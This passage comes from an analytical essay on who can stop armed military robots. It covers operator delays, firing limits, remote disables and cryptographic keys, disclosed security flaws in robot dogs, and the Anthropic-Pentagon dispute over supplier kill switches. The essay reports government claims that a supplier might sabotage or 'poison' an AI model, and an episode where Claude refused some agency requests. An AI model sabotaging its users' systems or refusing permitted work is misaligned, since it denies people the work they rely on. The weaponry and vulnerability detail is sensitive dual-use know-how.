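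*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts worked on something close to their real jobs. That is encouraging for professional robot operators, but the Patriot crews were also trained people doing their real jobs. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors from automation bias when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a robot's target recognition may therefore make its operator worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

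### Five robots and one operator

The 3.5-second estimate assumes that the operator is already looking at the right screen. Suppose one person supervises five robots whose guns select targets automatically, and looks at each video feed for four seconds in turn. A surrender has a four-in-five chance of happening on a feed that the operator isn't watching. The operator then takes another 8 seconds on average, and up to 16, to return to that feed. Averaged over all cases, the extra wait is 6.4 seconds, which brings the total to 9.9 seconds. A Droid could fire roughly 75 to 100 of its 300 rounds in that time.

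This model is optimistic because it assumes the operator never becomes so absorbed in one robot's fight that they neglect the other four. Software could flag the feed that needs attention, but the operator would then depend on it to detect the surrender, which it may do badly.

Remotely operated robots don't have this problem in the same form. Their guns fire only on an operator's command, so an operator controlling five of them will mostly miss chances to shoot. An army could get a similar result with more autonomous robots by enabling the gun only on the robot shown on the operator's main screen, but it would lose much of the labour saving that makes it attractive to have one operator for five robots.

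Boredom causes delays too. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch a display for rare events begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. The general who commissioned Hawley's study was worried about Patriot operators' "lack of vigilance" and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley describes *situational awareness* as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator who looks up from a phone has to do all three again. If that takes 8 seconds instead of the 2.5 allowed above for noticing and deciding, the total delay becomes 9 seconds, long enough for a belt-fed gun to fire 105 rounds at 700 rounds a minute.

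Stopping a gun should take less time than taking over its aim, because the operator doesn't need to understand the whole scene first. Training could therefore teach operators to stop the gun whenever they feel lost, and then work out what is going on. Whether they would do so depends on how dangerous a needless stop would be. On a quiet road, soldiers would lose a few seconds of cover, but during an assault, the soldiers behind the gun could be killed.

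### Limits set beforehand

Supporters of the American approach can reasonably reply that if a person is too slow to veto a burst, a commander can restrict the weapon before it fires. For example, an end-stop limits how far a turret can turn, however alert the operator is. Designers can also automate only some of a weapon's functions. Firlej and Taeihagh cite Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, which finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire or move by itself.

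| Limit | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire outside a permitted arc or zone | Fire at a civilian who walks into the zone |
| Time | A forgotten robot staying armed for days | A mistake in the first minute |
| Ammunition | A long burst or a long series of attacks | The first few rounds |
| Target type | Fire at anything the software doesn't recognise as a permitted target | Fire at something it misidentifies |

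The first three limits can work without understanding the scene, which makes them dependable, but for the same reason they don't adjust when the scene changes. A commander may have good reason to believe that no civilians use a road at dawn. If shelling starts in a village down the road at nine o'clock, families may be walking along the road by ten, within the permitted arc and hours.

The limit on target type is supposed to deal with this, but it depends on the software identifying targets correctly. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were such a limit, and the Tornado met them by descending to land. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Limits set beforehand can be badly wrong even after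 experts have spent years on them, so someone still has to notice when they are.

Limits are most useful when they give the operator enough time to veto an attack. Suppose a gun that chooses its own targets may fire only five rounds at a time, which takes less than half a second, and must then wait four seconds. An operator who needs 3.5 seconds to intervene can't stop the first burst, but can stop the second. If a soldier surrenders just as the gun opens fire, it fires five rounds before the operator stops it, instead of the 41 it would fire without the limit. Five rounds can still kill, and a gun that averages about 70 rounds a minute may not stop a determined assault. It would be nearly useless against a swarm of drones, but the case for a pause is weaker there because the targets aren't people.

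The pause also works only if someone is watching. If the operator is asleep, a five-round limit slows a mistaken attack but doesn't stop it. A safer design would keep the gun from firing again until the operator confirmed the target, but that would also require a person and a working link.

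## How a robot could be disabled remotely, and how that could be misused

An operator can call off an attack only while still in control of the robot. If Russian soldiers captured a Droid TW 12.7, its Ukrainian crew would want to disable it before the Russians could use it against Ukrainian forces. A *remote disable* stops the robot from a distance, either through a command or because its authorisation expires. People often call this a kill switch when the manufacturer controls it. The best-known wartime precedent involves farm machinery.

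### The harvesters of Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. A local contact quoted in Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* said the thieves then found they couldn't turn on the combine harvesters, because somebody had locked them remotely. Satellite tracking placed the machines in a Chechen village.

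Most of this story comes from that one contact, whom CNN didn't name for safety reasons. DW added some support, reporting that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment was also looted, had commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines were remotely locked. Neither report identifies who sent the command.

The lock didn't prevent the theft, and the thieves may have later bypassed it. The contact said they seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to do so, and could sell the harvesters for parts even if that failed. Some experts told DW that hackers might get the machines running again. That seems plausible, since some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions.

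A harvester is also easier to lock remotely than a military robot. It stays connected to commercial services throughout its working life, and a thief may not expect a lock. Soldiers who capture an armed robot would expect one and could try to block the command.

### Five ways to disable a distant robot

Armies often run their equipment on isolated networks, with no connection to the internet, to keep intruders out. This also keeps out the manufacturer.

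| Method | Connection it needs | On an isolated military network |
|---|---|---|
| Signed stop command | A link that can deliver one short message | A message from the maker never arrives, so the army has to send its own |
| Lapsing authorisation | A link for each renewal, but none to expire | The robot stops unless the army can renew the authorisation itself |
| Software update | A link that can carry a large file, or a technician with a cable | Arrives only if the army's own staff install it |
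| Withdrawal of a cloud service | Regular contact with the maker's servers | No effect on a robot that already works without them |
| Location limit | Satellite navigation and a stored map, but no command link | Still works, though the map may be out of date |

A robot that relies on a stop command keeps working if its link is down, because the command can't reach it. A robot that needs its authorisation renewed over the link will stop once the current authorisation expires. An army will therefore prefer expiring authorisations if it is worried about capture, and stop commands if it is worried about jamming.

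Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot already has many of the parts needed for an authorisation that lapses. The licence format Boston Dynamics (2022) published ties each licence to one robot's serial number, with a start date, an end date and a list of features. According to Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*, an owner can install new licences manually or let Spot fetch them automatically from the company's server. An expired licence might only switch off optional features. But Gizmodo (2021), covering an art stunt in which people drove an armed Spot over the internet, reported that the company could remotely disable a robot if its user broke the terms of sale.

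Spot's software stop works like a permission to operate that expires within seconds. Boston Dynamics says a controller can also withdraw that permission immediately by checking in and denying it.

A software update could disable a robot by replacing its control program with one that won't run. This method is slow because a careful army tests each update before installing it, and the army would probably notice the problem. An accident is the bigger danger, since a faulty update could disable every robot that installs it.

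Withdrawing a cloud service stops only the functions that depend on it, such as logging in, downloading maps or relaying video. SpaceX's Starlink restrictions in October 2026 affected fast Ukrainian drones in a similar way.

A robot with a location limit checks its position against a permitted area and stops if it leaves. DW reported that the stolen farm machines had such a virtual perimeter. It would have worked well against a 700-mile journey, but it wouldn't stop Russian soldiers from turning a captured Droid around at the same intersection. Designers also have to decide what the robot does when jamming prevents it from determining its position. If it stops, the enemy can disable it by jamming satellite navigation, but if it carries on, a captor can use the same jamming to defeat the limit.

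### How long an authorisation should last

Suppose a robot can operate for only 24 hours after its last renewal, and renews whenever it can reach headquarters. An enemy who captures it can use it for up to 24 hours after headquarters notices the loss and stops renewing. If a friendly unit loses contact for 36 hours, its robot will not work for the last 12.

| Authorisation lasts | Longest a captor can use the robot | Time a friendly unit is without its robot in a 36-hour outage |
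|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 35 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | none |

Up to 36 hours, every hour taken from the captor is also taken from the friendly unit. The robot's software can't distinguish the two cases because the renewals have stopped in both.

An army could choose the period by comparing the effects of adding one more hour. The extra hour helps every captor, but it also helps every friendly unit whose outage lasts longer than the current period. Suppose the enemy captures two robots a month, friendly units have 40 outages a month, and planners consider an hour of enemy use four times as harmful as an hour without a robot. The extra hour then does 2 × 4 = 8 units of harm and prevents 40 × P units, where P is the share of outages that last longer than the current period. The harm done equals the harm prevented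 when P = 8/40, or 20%, so if one outage in five lasts longer than six hours, the best period is six hours.

This calculation treats every hour without a robot as equally harmful, which is too optimistic. A unit that has been out of contact for two days may well be surrounded, and would need the robot's gun more than a unit with a broken antenna. The enemy can also choose how long to jam. If authorisations last an hour, jamming for about an hour disables every robot that can't renew, until contact returns. If they last 24 hours, the enemy has to keep a jammer running for a day, which gives Ukrainian drone crews longer to find and destroy it.

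To soften the trade-off, an officer near the front could renew the authorisation with a physical key, kept well away from the robot so that the enemy is less likely to capture both. The authorisation could also cover only the weapon, so that the robot could still drive back to its crew after the authorisation expired. In either case the crew needs a warning hours before the deadline, so that the gun does not stop working in the middle of an assault.

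### Checking who sent the command

A *digital signature* lets a robot check that a command came from someone entitled to send it. Headquarters holds a secret number called a private key, and the robot stores a matching public key. Software at headquarters computes the signature from the private key and the exact text of the command. The robot then uses the public key to check that the signature fits the text. If anyone alters the command, the check fails. A sound signature method also makes it impractical to forge a signature without the private key.

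The signed text of a stop command should name the robot it is for and include a counter or expiry time. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine command and resend it later, or send it to a different robot. A signature doesn't prevent jammers from blocking the command, or show that the person who signed it made the right decision.

If every robot in a fleet contains the same secret key, an enemy who extracts it from one captured robot could forge commands to all the others. Public keys reduce this danger, because a captured robot contains nothing that can sign a command. But if one private key at headquarters controls 1,000 robots, that key is a *single point of failure*, and a thief who copies it can disable them all. If each robot has its own pair of keys, a stolen private key works on only one robot, though a thief could still copy all 1,000 if the army keeps them in the same poorly protected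 place. Headquarters could still stop the whole fleet for a ceasefire by sending 1,000 separate commands, which is little work for a computer. It could also require two officers to sign any command that affects more than a few robots.

Anti-tamper hardware protects the robot itself. A secure chip can store the robot's secrets and erase them if someone opens the case. It can also block any software that the owner hasn't signed, so a captor can't simply install a version without the lock. With enough time, though, skilled engineers could replace the robot's computer and connect their own to the motors and gun. The hardware mainly delays the enemy, which is still valuable if it stops them from using the robot in the same battle.

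### Flaws in robots already on sale

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that the Chinese company Unitree had shipped its Go1, a cheap robot dog, with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with a single access key could watch through the cameras of any connected Go1 and, in some cases, control it. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reported that 1,919 devices had connected at some point, but only two were still active.

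Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained the management key, and that it had shut the service down, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether the company had intended a backdoor or had just programmed sloppily. According to the timeline in AHA!'s formal disclosure, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), Unitree cancelled the key within two days of the public disclosure, but it had been warned about a suspected backdoor in December 2023.

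By then, US Marines had fired a rocket launcher from what appeared to be the same model. *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat* (Marty, 2023) places the test at Twentynine Palms, California, on 9 September 2023. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* identified the robot from photographs as a Go1, which anyone could buy online for $2,700 to $3,500. According to VICE's *US Marines Strapped a Rocket Launcher to a Robot Dog*, a Marine involved called it "not a mil spec platform" and said the military wouldn't issue it to troops.

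The Marines were mainly testing a remote trigger, according to OODA Loop's *U.S. Marines Test Robot Dog Armed With A Rocket Launcher*, and the robot was a convenient platform for it. Someone who hijacked the Go1 therefore wouldn't necessarily have been able to fire the launcher. They might have been able to change where it pointed, although the robot sat between sandbags here. None of these accounts reports that the robot was online or that anyone interfered with it.

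Unitree repeated the shared-key mistake in later models. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a flaw affecting two of its robot dogs and two of its humanoids, which all had the same built-in keys. Someone within short radio range could take complete control of a robot and then use it to take over others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) gave no count of exposed machines, but Makris was worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models. Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. After they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

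Giving each robot its own key doesn't help if a server releases the keys to the wrong people. In 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme found that Unitree's cloud service would release a G1 humanoid's key to any logged-in customer, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree responded much better this time, fixing the server within about two months of his report and paying him a $5,000 reward, according to Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Shark's robot vacuums each had their own digital certificate, but someone could use a certificate taken from one to command others in the same region, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The manufacturer has since fixed this.

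The flaws most relevant to armed robots are in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, the base for CODiAQ. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, warned in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) that one software version neither encrypted commands nor checked who sent them, so an outsider could pose as the control tablet. An INCIBE notice with the same title, published in July 2026, described flaws in a version of the control app that could let an intruder on the robot's own network send it commands, including the emergency stop, and keep the real operator from regaining control. Neither notice listed a fix or any known attacks.

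Neither warning mentions weapons, and an armed version may use different radios and software. Still, an enemy who could send a false emergency stop could halt the robot without jamming its radio, so an army buying a CODiAQ should ask for evidence that the robot authenticates stop commands.

New flaws keep appearing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rated an October 2026 flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog at 9.4 out of 10 for severity, though no attacks using it were known. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that a database launched in December listed confirmed fixes for only 127 of its 255 robot-specific flaws.

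The robotics security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to keep their robots on isolated networks and turn off Bluetooth. These are sensible precautions against intruders, but they also keep the maker's security fixes and stop commands from reaching the robot unless someone delivers them by hand.

The US government has tried to limit the risk by restricting where robots come from. In July 2026 the telecoms regulator, the FCC, stopped authorising most new models of foreign-made mobile robot, citing a national security finding that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". But the rule doesn't cover purchases by the federal government, according to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), so it wouldn't have stopped the Marines from buying a Go1. It also doesn't address flaws in American robots such as the Vision 60.

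## Whether the manufacturer or the government should hold the switch

Even if the makers fixed all these flaws, someone would still hold the keys that can legitimately stop a robot. The main candidates are the company that built it and the government whose troops use it. Companies have a good case for deciding before a sale which customers and uses to accept, but a much weaker case for being able to stop a robot that soldiers already rely on. In June 2026, President Trump ordered US national security agencies to make sure that no company could stop such a robot on its own.

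### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose mobile robots. They also promised not to help others do so, to review customers' plans where possible, and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They argued that arming robots anyone can buy would create new dangers and damage public trust in unarmed ones.

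In their pledge, the companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law, and they did not condemn machines built as weapons from the start, such as the Droid TW 12.7. They can still sell armies unarmed robots for scouting or bomb disposal. Clearpath had made a similar distinction in 2014, when it promised not to make killer robots but kept its military customers.

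Terms of sale give such promises some force. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to use Spot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate people with it. When an art group mounted a paintball gun on one in 2021, the company warned that anyone who broke the terms would lose the warranty, updates and repairs. That penalty works slowly, because the robot keeps running until something breaks. Gizmodo reported at the time that the company could also disable a robot remotely. That would work much faster, but a stop command can't reach a robot that never connects to the company.

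Neither penalty helps much when a company sells cheap robots online to anyone. Unitree signed the pledge, and less than a year later US Marines fired a rocket launcher from what appeared to be one of its Go1 robots.

Ghost Robotics did not sign the pledge. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, told TechCrunch in 2021 that the company wouldn't dictate how government customers used its robots, though it would sell only to the United States and its allies. Other companies supply the weapons, as Skyborne does for CODiAQ. An army that Boston Dynamics turned away could buy Ghost's Vision 60 instead, so the pledge probably affects which robots carry guns more than how many do.

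### What a manufacturer knows and what it can't see

A manufacturer knows its product's limits better than most buyers do. An army sees a robot in demonstrations and trials, while the manufacturer's engineers have watched it fail for years, often in ways the sales material doesn't mention. A manufacturer can also shut down a machine its owner has lost control of, as someone apparently did with the harvesters stolen from Melitopol. Its staff may also not want to help with some uses, and it would be strange if weapons makers, unlike most businesses, could not turn down work they object to.

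But these arguments support different powers. A manufacturer that knows a robot's limits has reason to give buyers test results and warnings, and to refuse a sale if the buyer ignores them. That knowledge doesn't equip its staff to judge a particular attack. If the robot is on an isolated military network, the company can't see the robot's video, doesn't know its orders, and might first hear of misuse from a newspaper. An army can disable stolen robots itself if it has the codes.

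The main objection to a manufacturer's switch is that it lets a private firm overrule a lawful chain of command. An officer who halts an armed robot answers to other officers and eventually to an elected government, whereas a manager at the manufacturer answers to the company's owners. The manager might be right to stop an attack, perhaps because the targets are civilians, but could also use the switch to stop one that should go ahead.

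Anyone who can pressure the company can also gain access to the switch. An enemy could hack its servers or bribe an employee, and its own government could order it to act, as the White House did when it asked SpaceX to restrict Starlink. The company can also change owners. In 2024, the South Korean arms manufacturer LIG Nex1 bought 60% of Ghost Robotics, which makes CODiAQ's legs. Ghost Robotics now has a foreign parent, though this is no great cause for alarm because South Korea is an American ally.

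### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, spent much of 2026 in court with the Pentagon over how far a supplier can restrict military use of its product. The case wasn't about robots, but one of Anthropic's restrictions covered autonomous weapons, and the government argued that the company might switch off its product during a military operation.

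US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

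The Pentagon later cited two episodes as reasons to distrust Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In the second episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links that episode to press reports about the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood, and Amodei told officials that the company didn't object to the use. Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

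The first episode is more troubling for anyone buying a weapon. An operator facing a diving drone has a few seconds, which isn't long enough to phone a supplier. But Claude would have kept working for a commander who broke the rule in an emergency, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using it.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a *supply chain risk*, which would exclude it from certain defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused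 it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

### The argument over a kill switch

Michael warned in his memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic could try to disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he said the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so.

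Anthropic replied in a filing to the appeals court that it had no kill switch for models the Pentagon had deployed and couldn't see how the Pentagon used them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to evidence in the California case, the Pentagon or one of its contractors runs a separate copy of Claude that Anthropic can't reach. That copy doesn't change by itself. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

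The government did not rebut this evidence. A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that no longer mentioned shutting Claude off and covered only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

A manufacturer can therefore limit a military product in several ways, which participants in the dispute often failed to distinguish. The table compares them and gives equivalents for an armed robot.

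| Kind of limit | In Anthropic's case | On an armed robot | Can the maker use it to stop a mission under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Terms of sale that forbid weapons | No, though it can sue or end the contract |
| Behaviour built in before delivery | Training that makes a model refuse some requests | Recognition software that won't mark people as targets | The product may refuse, but the maker can't choose when |
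| Remote disable | None on Pentagon systems | Stop command or lapsing licence | Yes, if the command arrives or the licence runs out |
| Control of updates | New versions of Claude | New firmware, recognition software and parts | Not usually, but the product falls behind without them |

Built-in behaviour can cause unintended trouble. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the military had a separate version. A robot with similar restrictions might refuse to track a legitimate target because it resembled a prohibited one, so the army would want to test for such refusals.

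In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found no good reason to think the company would sabotage its models, and pointed out that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. One of the two laws Hegseth had used covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that an open disagreement about contract terms doesn't qualify. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

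But in the latest ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) This law defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny explains that the majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. On the missing kill switch, the judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

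Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, and that Congress hadn't meant it for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority is right that a supplier doesn't need a remote switch to have power over its customer. An army must either trust whoever writes the updates or let the product become outdated. But this is true of every AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes another judge in the majority, Neomi Rao, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", and a rival's model would be one too. By the majority's own account, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it refused to accept a contract term. Boston Dynamics also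 forbids weapons in its terms of sale. If the Pentagon came to depend on its Spot robot and demanded permission to use it for any lawful purpose, the same reasoning might apply to that company, even if it couldn't switch the robots off.

The ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

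### What NSPM-11 requires

While both courts were considering the dispute, Trump tried to settle the general question by order. On 5 June he signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system that American personnel rely on for their missions.

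The rule applies to having the capability, so a company's promise never to use its kill switch wouldn't be enough. Yet agencies may enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause would leave the capability in place and only let the government penalize a company for using it. To comply fully, the Pentagon would need engineers to check what commands a robot accepts and from whom.

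The wording is also ambiguous, because "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" could apply to the whole list or only to "materially modify". On the first reading, a manufacturer could keep a remote disable that works only with the government's consent, while on the second it couldn't have one at all. The memorandum's punctuation slightly favours the second reading, but the first seems more practical, since the government might want a manufacturer's help to disable a robot that an enemy had captured.

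It is less clear whether the rule covers a robot's ordinary *firmware*, the built-in software that runs its motors and radios. NSPM-11 uses an existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. The definition also refers to perceiving an environment and building models of it. CODiAQ's target recognition clearly qualifies, while code that only turns a motor at the speed an operator commands probably doesn't. The software that keeps a four-legged robot balanced is a borderline case, especially if its developers trained it by machine learning.

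However, NSPM-11 may also apply to firmware that isn't AI. If Ghost Robotics could send a CODiAQ an update that stopped the robot from starting, it could also disable the robot's target recognition. The memorandum's stated aim is a supply chain that nobody can sever "in times of conflict", which suggests that agencies should count such an update as disabling an AI system. A robot with only a camera, a radio and a gun, and no AI, would apparently fall outside the rule. Its manufacturer could keep a kill switch without conflicting with NSPM-11, although the soldiers relying on the gun would be in the same danger. A careful buyer would put the same requirement in the contract for every armed robot.

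Keeping robots on an isolated network would satisfy much of the rule, but the army would still need permanent licences or its own way to renew expiring ones.

The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, and defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is consistent with the ban on outside switches if the robot's operators and commanders do the monitoring and correcting. The army can still have its own switch under the ban, and if anything that switch is more important when the manufacturer doesn't have one.

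The two demands conflict when only the manufacturer knows that something is wrong. For example, Skyborne might discover a fault that leaves the weapon armed after one restart in a thousand, while the 14 CODiAQs are each restarting ten times a day. If finding the right official and persuading the Pentagon to stop the robots takes two days, they will restart 280 times in the meantime, and the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁰, or about 24%. If the Pentagon acts within an hour, the chance is about 0.6%. If the government holds the switch, it therefore needs a duty officer who can take such a call at any time and order a stop, preferably without waiting for a committee.

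Enforcement of the memorandum depends mainly on contracts. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum. It covers only American national security agencies, so it does not apply to a city police force or a foreign army that buys the same robot.

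### European doubts about the F-35

Foreign buyers of American weapons have to worry about the US government as well as the manufacturer. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine, Europeans began asking whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, cited doubts about American predictability when discussing whether to buy the aircraft. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, and there is no public evidence of one.

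The denial didn't remove the underlying problem, which is that F-35s need American spare parts, software and *mission data files*, which describe the radar signals and other signs by which the aircraft recognises threats. If the United States stopped supplying these, European F-35s could still take off the next morning, but over the following months fewer of them would be fit to fly, and their pilots would have less information about new threats. Israel is less exposed because it negotiated the right to install its own systems on its aircraft.

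This resembles the D.C. Circuit's argument about Claude, except that here a government takes the supplier's place. An armed robot with target-recognition software would have the same weakness, because it needs new training images as uniforms and vehicles change, and whoever provides them can make the robot less useful by stopping.

The US government can also act much faster than that. On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's foreign employees, according to the statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) explains that the company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic couldn't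 cut off the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems in this way. A European army whose robots had to log in to an American company's servers could lose access as those customers did, and its commanders might learn of the order only when the robots stopped.

### Handing over or sharing the keys

The simplest way to take the switch away from a manufacturer is to replace the manufacturer's keys on delivery. The army creates its own keys, loads the public ones into the robot and deletes the manufacturer's. The robot then accepts stop commands only from the army. Software updates can require two signatures, one from the manufacturer to show that the update is genuine and one from the army to show that the army has tested and approved it. Neither could then change the software alone, which is close to what NSPM-11 calls for.

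If the government holds the codes, the army has to guard them competently, and the manufacturer can't help if the army loses them. Government control also removes a possible check on the government. If a regime ordered its robots to fire on protesters, nobody outside the chain of command could stop the robots remotely. That's a serious drawback, but a manufacturer's switch is a poor remedy, since such a regime could seize the company or disconnect the robots first. Refusing to sell the regime armed robots would work better, as long as other suppliers refused too.

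From the late 1950s until 1963, British crews operated American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key, so either country could prevent a launch. But a similar rule for stopping a robot would let either person keep it running by refusing to agree.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an enemy or a rogue insider has a 5% chance of gaining control of any one key in a year, and each keyholder has a 10% chance of being out of reach when the army needs to stop a robot. If these events are independent, a rule that accepts any two of three keys has about a 0.7% chance of allowing a wrongful stop in a year (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). The other figures are calculated the same way.

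| Who can send the stop command | Chance in a year that an attacker could send it | Chance that a needed stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 10% |
| Either of two | 9.8% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.3% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to act protects against both lost contact and stolen keys better than relying on a single keyholder, which explains its appeal. The advantage shrinks if the keyholders aren't independent. One broken cable could cut off three officers in the same headquarters, and one intruder might steal all three keys.

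Stopping one gun and permanently disabling a fleet also call for different rules. An operator who sees someone surrender must be able to stop the gun alone, because finding a second keyholder would take longer than the burst. Permanently disabling a fleet is seldom as urgent and much harder to undo, so it makes sense to require two of three keys. A European army buying American robots could keep two keys and leave the third with the seller. The army could then disable its robots without American permission, and could ask the seller for help if it lost a key. The seller couldn't disable them alone, though it could still stop sending spare parts.

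## How armed robots are stopped from outside

A shared key doesn't help the people a robot is attacking, because they don't have one. If nobody on the robot's own side can or will stop it, the people under attack have to destroy it, trap it or wait for its battery to run down. Jamming or a software flaw may sometimes stop it, but in Ukraine both armies mostly use explosives, usually delivered by small aerial drones.

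### How Ukraine and Russia lose ground robots

Russian drones cause most Ukrainian ground robot losses, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and crashes into the target. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) lists mines, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain as other causes. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) also reports artillery attacks on robots collecting the wounded. Mud and rough ground wear out tracks and motors too.

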